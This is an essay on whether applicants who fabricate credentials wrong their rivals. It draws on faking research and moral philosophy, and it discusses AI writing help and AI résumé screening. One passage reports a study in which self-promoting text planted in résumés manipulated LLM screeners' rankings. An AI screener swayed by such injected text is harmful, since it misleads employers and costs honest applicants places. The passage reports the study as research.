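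Employers can lose more than this if fakers are worse workers in ways the test doesn't measure. *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures, Hiring Decisions, and Employee Performance*, which compared actual applicants' scores with their honest ones, reports that fakers performed worse than non-fakers. An honest applicant, though, can lose her place to a competent faker just as easily as to a bad one.

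### Claiming experience that nobody has

Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2009), in *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*, studied a kind of faking close to fabricating a credential. They used data from 17,368 applicants for entry-level professional jobs with the US government. Three of the background questions were about things that did not exist: an official form, a budgeting technique and a method for avoiding conflict in teams. Despite a warning that the employer could check their answers and reject or dismiss anyone who lied, 24% of applicants claimed experience with at least one. About 8% claimed at least two, and 1% claimed all three.

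The budgeting question also asked for details. Among 50 people who said they used the imaginary technique often or very often, 44% left the details blank. One wrote, "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often." Levashina and colleagues think most of the false claims were intentional, which seems plausible.

When asked how many times they had used the form in the past year, only 2% of applicants claimed to have used it, while 21% made a false claim on the vaguer question about avoiding conflict. Levashina and colleagues suggest that people fake less when an answer is specific and easy to check. If so, forged documents should be rarer than invented experience, since a certificate names an institution that can confirm or deny it.

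Applicants who claimed one of the three imaginary items scored 0.35 standard deviations above the honest group on the background questionnaire, and those who claimed all three scored 0.91 above it. The imaginary items did not count towards the score, so these applicants had probably exaggerated elsewhere too. On tests of job knowledge and verbal ability, where lying doesn't help, they did worse than the honest group.

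The three tests used the same scale, with an average of 100, so each group's average scores can be added together. The total is about 301 for the honest group, and about 298, 296 and 281 for people who claimed one, two and three imaginary things. An employer that gave the tests equal weight would therefore have ranked the honest applicants higher on average. Able applicants were less likely to fake, but ability was more strongly associated with a high background score among fakers than among honest applicants. An able faker could still do well on all three tests and take a place from an honest applicant near the cutoff. Levashina and colleagues did not report who got the jobs, so we don't know how often that happened.

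Interviews give applicants more room to invent things. Buehl and Melchers (2017), in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior in Interviews*, cite earlier research in which over 90% of applicants admitted to lying at least once in an interview. The research they describe also counts slightly overstating a skill, hiding a weakness and insincerely praising the interviewer, so the figure isn't the share of applicants who made up a job. Buehl and Melchers distinguish how often people fake from how well it works, because a lie displaces another applicant only if it impresses the interviewer. Their own two studies found no evidence that ability or social skill made faking more effective in interviews, so the advantage that able fakers had on the government questionnaire may not extend to interviews.

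### When most applicants do it

If every applicant inflated their score by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. Rosse and colleagues point out that faking affects who gets hired because some people do much more of it than others. An applicant should therefore gain most from lying when few rivals lie.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, found a similar effect when AI models ranked job applicants. They created pools of ten résumés for an IT support job and added self-promoting text to some of them. The text manipulated the ranking but wasn't a fabricated credential, because it claimed no new qualification. When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé contained the text, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that résumé about four places higher on average. GPT-4o-mini ranked it 0.6 or 2.4 places higher,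 depending on the text. With DeepSeek, the advantage shrank as more résumés contained the text and almost vanished once about eight in ten did.

When one résumé rises four places in a strict ranking, the others fall by a total of four places. The nine other candidates would each fall less than half a place on average, which might change nothing or might keep one of them from getting an interview, depending on where the employer set the cutoff. Baxi and colleagues didn't examine what happened to the unaltered résumés or simulate a shortlist.

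Altering a résumé had less effect when candidates differed in quality, but it still had some. In other pools, five candidates had ten years' experience and five had five years'. Less experienced candidates sometimes overtook more experienced ones, and in the worst case, with DeepSeek, altering a less experienced candidate's résumé raised it 6.5 places on average. Both models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the gains may differ in size with current screening tools.

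Honest applicants can still be displaced when nearly everyone cheats. Suppose eight of ten equally qualified candidates cheat and take the top eight ranks. Without cheating, each of the ten would have ranked 5.5th on average. The cheats gain an average of one place each, but the two honest candidates lose an average of four. Little of this can have happened with DeepSeek, because hardly any altered résumés rose at all once most of the pool contained the text. It could still happen with another selector, and a small average gain for the cheats would not show that honest applicants were unharmed.

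### From lies to lost places

The number of places liars take from other applicants depends on how much their lies improve their chances, as well as on how many people lie. If selectors would fill every place with or without the lies, and each contest has at most one liar, the expected number of places taken is the number of liars multiplied by the average increase in their chances. Suppose that in 1,000 such contests, 20 people forge references, and each raises their chance of getting the job from 8% to 20%. On average, they take 2.4 jobs from other applicants. In another 1,000 contests, 240 people exaggerate their experience, and each raises their chance from 10% to 11%. They also take 2.4 jobs on average, although there are twelve times as many of them.

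Levashina and colleagues measured the first of these quantities, the number of people who claim experience they don't have, for one employer. Peterson and colleagues came close to measuring the second, but they studied faking on a questionnaire, for a job that didn't exist. Neither group measured how much a forged degree, reference or payslip improves an applicant's chances, or identified the person who would otherwise have been hired. Both studied only hiring, so we can learn little from their figures about university places, grants or tenancies.

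Employers' records could supply some of the missing evidence. If someone got a job using a certificate bought from David Grundy, the online forger, and the employer kept its shortlisting scores, a researcher could subtract the points the certificate earned and rank the applicants again to see who would have come first. This would work for employers that score applicants by a fixed rule. If a panel chose the person it liked best, the researcher would have to ask its members whom they would have chosen instead, perhaps years later.

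## Why losing to a fabricator is a wrong and not only a disappointment

Ruth lost the job in Hull because Colin lied, but that alone doesn't show that he wronged her. People take jobs from one another all the time without wronging anyone. If Colin's glowing reference had been genuine, Ruth would have lost the same salary and had no grounds for complaint against him.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may punish people only for conduct that damages others, but that such damage does not always justify punishment. For example, "whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession, or in a competitive examination" benefits from the losers' wasted effort. Mill thought the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this suffering, because everyone gains when people pursue their aims without worrying about it. In his view, society interferes only when the winner has used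 means that it is against the general interest to allow, namely fraud, treachery or force.

Mill's defence of competition doesn't protect Colin, because he used fraud. But Mill makes that exception for the general interest, and the passage leaves open whether fraud also wrongs the losing candidate. Ruth's objection to forged references might be the same as anyone else's in Hull. In *Competition Wrongs*, Cornell (2020) gives the example of tax evasion, which can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Other people may be indignant about a wrong, but a person it was done to could resent it on her own account and expect an apology or compensation.

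In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg treats harm as the invasion of an interest, and a person has an interest in whatever she stands to gain or lose by. Wanting something badly isn't enough to give her an interest in it. A football fan with no money on the match may be miserable when his team loses, but on Feinberg's account he is only disappointed. Ruth has lost a salary, and Feinberg counts financial sufficiency as a basic interest because people need it to pursue almost any other goal.

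But an unemployed applicant who loses to a better candidate suffers the same setback. Engelen, a philosopher at Tilburg University, argues that contests for jobs, grants and university places predictably harm people even though they can be a fair way to choose. In his later work on criminal law, Feinberg held that the law should prohibit only setbacks that are also wrongs, meaning that someone violated the victim's rights without justification. On that definition, Colin wronged Ruth only if he violated one of her rights.

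### An argument from the terms of the contest

The case for saying that he did violate one can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Applicants compete on the understanding that the selector will apply its stated criteria to true information.
2. Each applicant therefore has a claim, against the selector and the other applicants, to a decision made on those terms.
3. A fabricator defeats that claim by getting the selector to apply the criteria to false information.
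4. As a result, a rival loses a place or part of her chance of one.
5. The fabricator therefore wrongs the rival, although he lied only to the selector.

A lie can wrong someone who was never told it. If a witness lies to a jury and an innocent defendant goes to prison as a result, she has a complaint against the witness even if he never spoke to her.

The second premise has to include the other applicants. The manager in Hull tried to apply her criteria properly, so if Ruth had a claim only against her, Ruth could hardly blame anyone. One reason to think applicants also owe one another honesty comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Cornell quotes. Hart argued that when people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right that those who benefit from their restraint follow the rules too. Colin benefited from Ruth's restraint, because her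 references were merely decent and his looked better beside them. He also benefited from the honesty of applicants in general, since a manager would ignore references if most were forged.

### A claim to fair consideration

The obvious objection to the second premise is that nobody has a right to a job. Ruth had no right to this one. The practice could have decided it didn't need a receptionist, and she would have had to accept that.

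A person can have a right to fair consideration without a right to the place. Judith Jarvis Thomson relied on a similar distinction in "Preferential Hiring" (1973), a defence of universities that favour women and black applicants over equally qualified white men. She argued that a stranger has no right to a benefit that is yours to give away, or even to an equal chance of it, but that members of a community do have a right to an equal chance at jobs that belong to the community. In her view, this right can be overridden by the community's need to make amends to people it has long excluded.

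The applicants have some claim to have the owner of the Hull practice keep to the terms he announced, because he advertised the job and they spent time applying on those terms. This includes Ruth, although Thomson's argument seems to leave her with a weak claim, since the practice is private and the owner could have given the job to his niece. Colin also wasn't free to decide on the owner's behalf to ignore the references, even if the owner could have chosen to do so himself.

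A forged will has the same structure. A woman can leave her house to anyone she likes, so her nephew has no right to inherit it. But if she meant to leave it to him and a neighbour forges a will naming himself as heir, the neighbour wrongs the nephew. Cornell finds similar cases in love, where nobody has a right to success. He thinks Wickham, in *Pride and Prejudice*, wrongs Darcy by deceiving Elizabeth Bennet, since Darcy suffers by the comparison. Some of Wickham's lies are about Darcy, which complicates the example, but Cornell believes Darcy would have had a complaint even if Wickham had only exaggerated his own merits.

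Ruth might also say that she deserved the job. Miller's *In Defence of Desert* says that people often appeal to desert when researchers ask them what is fair. His earlier article "Deserving Jobs" (1992) defends the common belief that the best-qualified applicant deserves the job. Thomas Mulligan goes further in *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2017), arguing that a just society would give everyone equal opportunity and then distribute social goods strictly on merit.

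Ruth's complaint would be stronger if she deserved the job, but it doesn't depend on that. No child deserves a school place for living 300 metres from the gate, yet a parent who gives a false address can still wrong the families who gave their real ones. If Colin were a superb receptionist whose real references were dull, he might deserve the job more than Ruth did, and she could still object to how he got it.

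### Deceiving the selector and cheating the rival

In *Cheating*, Green (2004) distinguishes cheating from deceiving, stealing and breaking promises. In his model case, the cheat breaks a fair and evenly enforced rule to gain an advantage over someone with whom he has a cooperative, rule-governed relationship.

This helps to explain how one lie can have two victims. A deceiver needs somebody to believe him, and a cheat needs somebody to gain an advantage over. Colin deceived the manager and cheated Ruth. Deception and cheating can also happen separately. A runner who openly starts before the gun cheats without deceiving anyone. A sole applicant who forges a certificate deceives the employer but has no rival to cheat.

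The rule needn't be written. Philosophy Now's *Galahad vs Odysseus*, an article about sport, mentions tennis players who, with no umpire present, call a ball out when they suspect it was in. They violate a code of behaviour rather than the rules, but everyone regards them as cheats. So Colin couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that the application form didn't mention forged references.

He and Ruth applied to the same manager for the same job, and each knew that the manager would compare their application with other people's. His better defence might be to deny that they had a cooperative relationship, since they never met and neither promised the other anything, but even this thin sort of cooperation seems enough for them to owe each other honesty.

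### Whether the rival needs a right

Cornell agrees that people can wrong their rivals by lying to someone else. One of his examples is an applicant who embellishes her application to a landlord and gets the flat another person had dreamed of. But he thinks it is a mistake to explain this wrong by appealing to the loser's rights.

Cornell first explains why competitors may normally harm each other. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a boxing match, in which each fighter may concentrate on winning without thought for his opponent, because the match would be pointless if they helped each other. Businesses have a similar licence to take each other's customers, since competition benefits the public. Anyone who competes in a way that undermines those benefits loses the licence and must answer to the people he harms. This resembles Mill's exception for fraud, but on Cornell's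 account the loser has a personal complaint.

Cornell has two main objections to the idea that competitors have a right to one another's compliance with the rules. The first is that it would create too many wrongs. A company surely doesn't wrong its competitors with a misleading advertisement that only drives away its own customers. Likewise, a forger who is rejected immediately because he misspelled the name of his university doesn't seem to have wronged the other applicants. The numbered argument avoids this result because it also requires a loss. Cornell would reply that a right not to lose out through someone's rule-breaking only renames the injury. He thinks a useful right would tell people beforehand what they are entitled to control.

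His other objection is that a right shared among competitors would leave out some of the people fabricators harm. Suppose Priya, at the end of the chain of clinics, never applied to Hull. She would then have no claim to fair consideration there, even though Colin's lie harmed her far more than it harmed Ruth. Cornell's account could allow Priya a complaint, because he asks whose loss the misconduct caused.

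Such complaints are hard to limit. If Priya then stops paying for piano lessons, Colin might also have wronged her piano teacher. Cornell sees the problem and would limit complaints by what the misconduct actually caused and by what is practical to administer. The argument from fair consideration makes it much clearer who has a complaint, but it excludes Priya.

Under both accounts, Ruth entered the contest, kept to its terms and lost because Colin did something that defeats the purpose of asking for references. He therefore can't rebut her complaint simply by showing that she had no right for him to violate.

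### Honest applicants who would have lost anyway

In the contest with 100 applicants for ten places, the applicant who should have ranked 39th would have lost even without the forged score. She may be furious when she hears about the forgery, but in Feinberg's terms her disappointment doesn't reflect a loss the forger caused. The fourth premise is false in her case, so it doesn't follow from the argument that he wronged her.

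The forger may have wronged the 39th applicant without harming her. A trespasser who walks through an empty house and touches nothing still violates the owner's right to keep him out. Similarly, the forger made the selector compare her with a false record, which perhaps violated her right to fair consideration. Cornell allows that a player may have such a complaint in a board game, where the players have agreed with one another to follow the rules, but he finds it implausible in business. An application process has more definite rules than a market but less of an agreement than a board game, so it isn't obvious whether the 39th applicant has this complaint. Even if she is due an apology, she lost no place that the selector could restore.

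When an ineligible person enters a random draw, every honest entrant has a small complaint against them. In a ranked selection, the honest applicant who would have placed 10th has a large complaint against the three forgers who together kept her out.

A fabricator seldom knows how the applicants would rank when he decides to lie. The ranking determines whether Colin wronged Ruth or some other applicant, but he would have been just as dishonest if he would have got the job without lying.

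### Defences a fabricator might offer

Colin can't excuse himself by saying that the manager turned Ruth down, because he misled the manager into that decision with a forged reference. If the manager was careless and never rang the clinic, Ruth may have a complaint against her too. Colin's defence works only if his lie made no difference. If the manager knew that the reference was forged and hired Colin because he was her cousin, Ruth should mainly blame the manager.

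Other fabricators object to the criterion. James Fitzjames Stephen's *Competitive Examinations*, a Victorian essay written when such tests were becoming popular for choosing public servants, complains that they reward accuracy, neatness and docility at the expense of originality. Stephen thought the best man would beat the worst but probably lose to many in between. If an original thinker who agrees with him forges his own marks, the examination still counts against every original thinker who sat it honestly.

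Stephen also claimed that Cambridge students who lost a fair examination bore the winner no ill will, though they might feel bitter about the system. This is one Victorian's impression, but it separates complaints about the system from complaints about the winner. People who lose under a poor criterion can blame whoever chose it. If the winner secretly exempted himself from that criterion, they can also blame him. The case is harder when the criterion is unjust and not merely silly.

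A more serious challenge to the first premise is that everyone exaggerates. If selectors expect this and allow for it, applicants may not be competing on the understanding that every word is true. But the claim that everyone exaggerates is often false. About three-quarters of the applicants whom Levashina and colleagues studied claimed none of the imaginary experience. In such a pool, an applicant who tells himself that everyone lies is competing mostly against people who haven't lied.

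Even where exaggeration is normal, it has limits. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that fair play is often consistent with breaking a game's rules, but accepts that a footballer can't win by shooting the referee and carrying the ball over the goal line. Employers know to discount an applicant's claim to be an excellent communicator, but they don't expect him to invent a former employer, and they can't allow for a lie they don't suspect. Honest coaching and editing don't cause this problem, because the selector still receives true information.

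Green's requirement of even-handed enforcement suggests when the defence might succeed. Suppose nearly everyone forges references, and the employer knows this but rejects only the forgers it dislikes. An applicant who forges one could reasonably say that he hadn't cheated the other forgers. He couldn't reasonably say the same to a rival who had sent a genuine reference.

Need is a more sympathetic defence. Many people would hesitate to blame a mother of three who forges a payslip to get a flat because she can't find anywhere to live. But she doesn't know who else has applied, and the next in line may be another mother of three who sent her real payslip. If she knew that the next in line was a banker looking for a second home, her case would be much stronger. She might then not have wronged the banker on Feinberg's definition, which requires a violation without justification.

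The fabricator may also be the best person for the job. If Colin turns out to be the best receptionist the practice has ever had, his lie may even have benefited the manager, though Ruth still lost the job because of it. Someone who thinks that jobs should go to those who deserve them may say that the right person won. Cornell's account also supports Ruth less clearly here, since the contest is usually meant to find the best person, and it is harder to argue that the lie defeated that purpose. But Colin had no way of comparing himself with the other applicants. If everyone who felt sure of being the best could write their own reference, references would soon be worthless to the manager.

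A nurse who qualified but lost her certificate in a war is easier to defend if she forges a replacement. The document is false, but the hospital judges her on training she did complete. She may still displace an honest rival who would have got the job if she had admitted she had no proof. But he lost to somebody who met the criterion, so his complaint is much weaker than Ruth's.

### A lie that cancels a rival's lie

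Nadia and Owen are competing for one scholarship. Her true score is 82 and his is 78. Owen forges an 88. Nadia finds out, can't prove it and forges a 90. She wins, as she would have if both had been honest.

In her favour, Nadia has taken nothing that Owen could have won honestly. There are no other applicants, so no honest person has lost anything. Owen also has weak grounds to complain about a trick he tried first. American courts recognise a similar defence, "unclean hands". Cornell describes how POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice maker, sued Coca-Cola over the label of a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 0.3% pomegranate juice. The court allowed Coca-Cola to argue that POM had misled customers too. Such a defence may block a complaint, but it doesn't make the label more accurate.

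Another of Cornell's cases is about whether one competitor's misconduct can justify another's. Amazon controlled 90% of the e-book market and sold popular titles for $9.99, which was about what it paid for them or less. Apple helped five large publishers force Amazon to give up control of its prices. An appeals court ruled two to one that Apple had broken competition law, but the dissenting judge thought Apple had helped competition by breaking up a monopoly. Cornell thinks the dispute depended on whether Apple's conduct was good for the market, because Amazon plainly had no right to its dominant position. By that standard, Nadia's lie has some justification, since the scholarship goes to the better candidate, but it also means that both of the funder's scores are forged.

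Nadia's defence gets much worse if there is a third applicant. Suppose Tess has an honest score of 85 and should have won, but Owen's forged 88 puts him ahead of her. If the funder later exposes Owen, the scholarship goes to Tess if Nadia has been honest, but Tess still gets nothing if Nadia has forged a 90. Nadia meant to cancel Owen's advantage, but she has taken the scholarship from Tess, who earned it.

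To cancel Owen's lie and do no other damage, Nadia would need to know every rival's true score and add the right amount to her own. Few applicants could know that much. With only the two of them in the contest, I think she deceived the funder without wronging Owen. An applicant who suspects that some of her rivals are lying can't use the same defence, because there may be no lie to cancel.

### A lie that gets round discrimination

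A landlord secretly and illegally rejects Muslim applicants. He asks for each applicant's religion on his form, and Farah, a Muslim who has guessed why, writes "Christian". Everything else in her application is true, and it is the best application he receives, so she gets the flat. Graham comes second, and he would have got it if she had told the truth about her religion.

Farah has displaced Graham but hasn't wronged him, because he would have had the flat only because the landlord discriminates. A claim to fair consideration can't include a claim that the landlord turn Muslims away. Green's account gives the same answer, because it counts breaking a rule as cheating only if the rule is fair. So does Cornell's, because Farah's lie doesn't defeat any legitimate purpose in choosing a tenant.

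Graham can reply that he didn't discriminate against anyone. He filled in the form truthfully, and now he has nowhere to live. Thomson considered a similar complaint from young white men who would lose university jobs under preferential hiring, although few of them had personally wronged anybody. She answered that they had still profited from wrongs the community had done to others. Graham was likewise about to profit from the landlord's wrong, without knowing it.

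The defence covers only the lie that gets round the discrimination. Suppose the landlord requires Muslims to earn at least £45,000 but everyone else only £30,000, and then chooses the qualifying applicant with the highest income. Farah, who is Muslim, earns £30,000 and forges a payslip for £50,000. Yusuf, who is also Muslim, sends his real payslip for £46,000, and nobody else earns as much. Farah can fairly say that she should never have had to show £45,000. But her forged payslip also puts her ahead of Yusuf, who met the same unfair requirement honestly and would otherwise have got the flat.

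## Honest self-presentation, exaggeration and fabrication

Suppose that Colin never applied to the practice in Hull, and that Ruth lost the job to Hannah instead. Hannah's sister, a magazine editor, had spent a weekend cutting Hannah's application from four pages to one and moving two years on a hotel reception desk from the bottom to the top. Everything in the application was true. The manager would have missed the hotel job in the longer version and hired Ruth.

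Ruth loses the same salary as she did to Colin's forgery, but she can hardly complain that the manager read a rival's application properly. Hannah's sister drew the manager's attention to true information, while Colin gave the manager false information to judge by.

Many applications fall between Hannah's and Colin's. Henle, Dineen and Duffy (2017), in *Assessing Intentional Resume Deception*, divide résumé fraud into fabrication (making something up), embellishment (exaggerating something broadly true) and omission (deliberately leaving out something relevant). They surveyed 194 American business students anonymously about their latest job search, and 27% admitted to some fabrication, 73% to some embellishment and 63% to some omission. Those figures include anyone who answered above "not at all" on a seven-point scale. Average answers about fabrication were close to the bottom of the scale,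 so most students had invented little or nothing.

### Four tests

Four questions help to classify a claim: whether it is false, whether the selector would rely on it, whether the contest's rules permit this kind of help, and whether the applicant could defend it if the selector asked how it got into the application. The table applies these questions to eight examples.

| What the applicant sends | Is it false? | Would the selector rely on it? | Do the rules permit it? | Could the applicant defend it? |
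|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guest happiness associate" reworded as "receptionist" | No, if that was the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A work history without three weeks in a bakery | No | Hardly | Yes, unless the form asks for every job | Yes |
| An average of 69.6% given as 70% | Slightly | Near a cutoff | If the form wants whole numbers | Usually |
| "Fluent" for intermediate French | Yes | If the job involves French | No | Not in French |
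| A ghostwritten scholarship essay | About who wrote it | Yes | Rarely | No |
| A reference the applicant drafted and the referee approved and signed | No, if the referee agrees with it | Yes | It varies | Usually |
| A work sample for a client who doesn't exist | Yes, if presented as a real job | Yes | No | No |
| A forged degree | Yes | Nearly always | No | No |

The reworded job title counts as honest self-presentation because the manager learns more from "receptionist" than from the hotel's own title. "Front office manager" would not count as honest, and Henle and colleagues give inflating a job title as an example of embellishment.

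Rounding 69.6% up to 70% is ordinary arithmetic, and it doesn't affect eligibility for a scholarship that requires 60%. If the scholarship requires 70%, rounding makes an ineligible applicant look eligible, and that applicant could take the award from someone who actually got 70%. The applicant can avoid the problem by writing 69.6%.

A panel that sets an essay usually wants to see how the applicant thinks and writes, so anyone who submits one is claiming to have written it. If the essay was ghostwritten, that claim is false even if all the facts in the essay are true. The same ghostwriter could honestly write a charity's grant application, because the funder wants to know about the charity's plans and doesn't assume the director wrote every sentence. It is less clear whether applicants can honestly have a scholarship essay proofread, so they need the panel to tell them how much help it allows.

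The signed reference differs from Colin's because a real referee vouches for it. If she signs the applicant's draft without reading it, the selector gets the applicant's opinion of himself. If she reads it and changes what she disagrees with, the selector gets an opinion she holds, though it may be warmer than the one she would have written. Many people will sign a reference that says "exceptional" but would never have chosen the word, so a selector who wants the referee's unprompted opinion has reason to forbid such drafts.

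A designer with no clients can invent a bakery and design its website to show what she can do. If she labels it as an exercise, she deceives nobody. The website becomes a fabricated credential if she says the bakery paid her for it, or if somebody else designed it.

### Where the tests disagree

Every CV leaves things out, so omission can't always be dishonest. Henle and colleagues count it as fraud to leave out a job that ended in dismissal for misconduct, or to remove dates to hide a long gap, but not to forget to mention an irrelevant short job. The first two need not involve a false statement, but they are suspect because the selector would probably have decided differently if she had known.

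That reason would also condemn omissions that seem innocent. Suppose an applicant removes the dates from her CV to hide two years of treatment for cancer. The gap might well put off an employer, and she would rather not explain it. Yet if the illness has no bearing on whether she can do the job, it's hard to see what she has done wrong. Her case resembles that of Farah, who lied to a landlord about her religion and displaced Graham without wronging him. So whether an omission is wrong depends partly on whether the selector was entitled to the information and whether the selector asked for it. If a form tells applicants to list every job in the last five years, an applicant who leaves one out has given a false answer.

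Ordinary people don't draw these lines sharply either. Henle and colleagues had 120 students rate how well 47 descriptions of misleading behaviour fitted each of the three kinds of fraud. The researchers dropped four descriptions, including "Kept information vague so it could not be easily verified", because the students didn't place them as expected.

Some statements are literally true and still deceive. A receptionist writes that she "doubled evening bookings", which rose from two a week to four. A student writes that he "studied at Oxford", where he attended a two-week summer course in rented rooms. Both chose those words because they expected them to mislead the selector, and both would lose the benefit if they explained them. Hannah's sister also chose what to emphasise, but what the manager came to believe about Hannah was true. The receptionist and the student are not strictly fabricators,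 since their claims were true, but a rival who lost to one of them would have much the same complaint as Ruth has against Colin.

Puffery is often false but deceives nobody. An applicant who says he is passionate about invoicing probably isn't, and the employer probably doesn't believe him. Applicants can excuse stock phrases like this one by saying that selectors allow for them, but they tend to use the same excuse for claims that selectors believe. *To Fake or Not to Fake* (Law, Bourdage and O'Neill, 2016) cites research on real job interviews in which interviewers spotted only 13% to 23% of the tactics that applicants used to manage the impression they made. If an applicant says he led a project when he only took the minutes, an interviewer will probably give him credit for leading it.

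### When selectors expect exaggeration

There is a better argument for exaggerating. Suppose Ruth's French is intermediate and she says so. The manager has learned that applicants overstate their language skills, so she takes "intermediate" to mean a few phrases from school. Ruth's true statement has misled the manager, who would have judged her French correctly if Ruth had said "fluent". On this argument, an applicant who wants to convey the truth should exaggerate by the usual amount.

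Selectors could correct for exaggeration if every applicant exaggerated by the same amount and every selector knew it. "Fluent" would then just mean intermediate. But applicants exaggerate by different amounts. Suppose that they rate their own French out of 100, and that 60% of them add ten points while the other 40% add nothing. The average inflation is six points, so a hiring manager deducts six from everyone. She then rates the exaggerators four points too high and the honest applicants six points too low. The exaggerators keep their ten-point advantage, and the ranking of the applicants doesn't change. To protect the honest ones, she would have to give self-ratings less weight or speak to the applicants in French.

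Honest applicants lose out when selectors expect exaggeration, and telling them that selectors will allow for it is no comfort. But that doesn't justify Ruth adding ten points of her own. Doing so would restore her position against the exaggerators, but it would also put her ahead of the 40% who added nothing, some of whom may speak better French. Nadia's forgery had the same problem, because she forged a mark to cancel Owen's and took the scholarship from Tess.

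Ruth's best answer is to be more specific. "I took phone bookings from French guests for a year" is harder to misread than "intermediate", and the manager can ask about it. This won't help on a form that offers only three boxes to tick. Selectors can also discourage exaggeration. In their own experiment, Law and colleagues found that warning applicants that interviewers could identify faking reduced several kinds of it, without making them think less of the process.

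### Honest help with writing

Help with writing can win jobs without any exaggeration. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work. Of the 480,948 new jobseekers who registered in June and July 2021, half got software that checked their profiles as they wrote. It underlined mistakes and suggested clearer wording, but it couldn't write a passage for them. The people who got the software were 8% more likely than the others to be hired within a month, and those hired earned 10% more an hour.

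The evidence suggests that clear writing helps applicants because it lets employers see what they can do, not because it signals ability or care. If it were such a signal, the software would have hidden signs that some applicants were less able or careful, and employers should have ended up disappointed. But employers privately rated the assisted workers no lower than the others and rehired them about as often.

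Some of the extra hires presumably got work that would otherwise have gone to other people. Wiles and colleagues say they can't measure this in their study. They expect the effect to be small, and perhaps even welcome if the work was taken from established freelancers, since newcomers find it hard to get started. An established freelancer might disagree, but if she lost a job because a rival's profile had become easier to read, the rival did no more to her than Hannah did to Ruth.

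Generative AI may weaken applications as evidence even when everything in them is true. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before AI chatbots became common, employers placed a high value on proposals tailored to the job. One standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job successfully. After chatbots spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also uses data from Freelancer.com, concludes that AI has made cover letters less informative.

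Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before the chatbots, not from observed changes in hiring. The simulation shows how able people might lose work to less able ones even when nobody lies.

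A tailored letter from a chatbot, even if everything in it was true, may have misled employers for a few months, because they used to read tailoring as a sign of effort. But Freelancer introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023, so applicants who used it were doing something the platform openly offered, and employers soon had little reason to read effort into a well-tailored proposal. Using a chatbot in an essay contest that requires applicants to do their own writing is different because it breaks the rules.

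AI help becomes fabrication when the tool adds a skill or job the applicant never had and she sends the application anyway. If she didn't read the draft closely enough to notice, she has been careless, and the selector is still misled.

### When AI reads the applications

Employers also use AI models to screen applications, and these models may favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots were common. Several AI models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, leaving the work history, skills and education unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

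Xu and colleagues measure a model's bias toward its own summaries as the difference between how often it chose them and how often it chose human-written ones, after allowing for the quality of the writing. The bias was between 67% and 82% for most of the models. A bias of 82% means the model would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. The results were mixed when the models compared their own summaries with those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries much more often than those of a Llama model, but GPT-4o showed no consistent bias.

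When all applicants use AI, their scores can depend on which model they use. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, with instructions not to fabricate credentials. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Given only the letter, they scored the same candidates about half a point above their average for letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash and about half a point below it for letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop.

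The gaps were much smaller when the evaluators also saw the CV. Gemini's advantage, for example, fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. This suggests that the preferences Xu and colleagues found would also shrink if the model were given the whole résumé, as an employer's screening tool normally is.

Small gaps can still move people across a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job on their CVs alone, treated the top 25 as the correct shortlist, and then added the letters. Even when everyone's letter came from the same model, about two of the 25 fell below the cutoff. In the worst combination, where the small Llama model wrote all the stronger candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote all the weaker ones', another 1.8 of the 25 fell below it on average. A real pool would rarely divide this way, so the usual effect should be smaller. The candidates also hadn't applied for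 these jobs, and "stronger" meant only that the evaluator had preferred their CVs.

The evaluators were probably responding to the writing itself. They gave higher scores to letters that stayed close to the wording of the job advertisement and were easier to read. Once Pagan and colleagues controlled for measurable features like these, knowing which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more about its score.

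### Unequal access and deceit

Pagan and colleagues see this as unfair to poorer applicants. They assume that people who can't pay for a leading model will run a small one on their own computers, and both small models they tested did badly. But someone without a subscription is surely more likely to use a free chatbot on the web than to install a language model. Price was also a poor guide to success in their results. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the cheaper hosted models, won the most head-to-head comparisons, and with letters alone the older GPT-4o-mini beat the newer GPT-5-mini. Whether an applicant picks an effective tool may therefore depend on luck as well as money.

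Either way, the applicant with the favoured letter hasn't deceived anyone. Her application was truthful, she used help that the employer hadn't forbidden, and she could say so if asked. A stronger candidate who loses to her has a complaint about the selection process, and should direct it to the employer, who chose the screening model and can change how it works. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for AI writing over human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

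We can tell the two complaints apart by imagining that everyone gets the same help for free. If all the applicants in Hull could have had Hannah's sister's help for a weekend, Ruth would have no complaint about the editing. Wiles and colleagues found that their software improved the worst writing most, so giving it to everyone might narrow the gap between good and bad writers. But if every applicant could get a forged degree for free, an honest one who refused it would be worse off than before.

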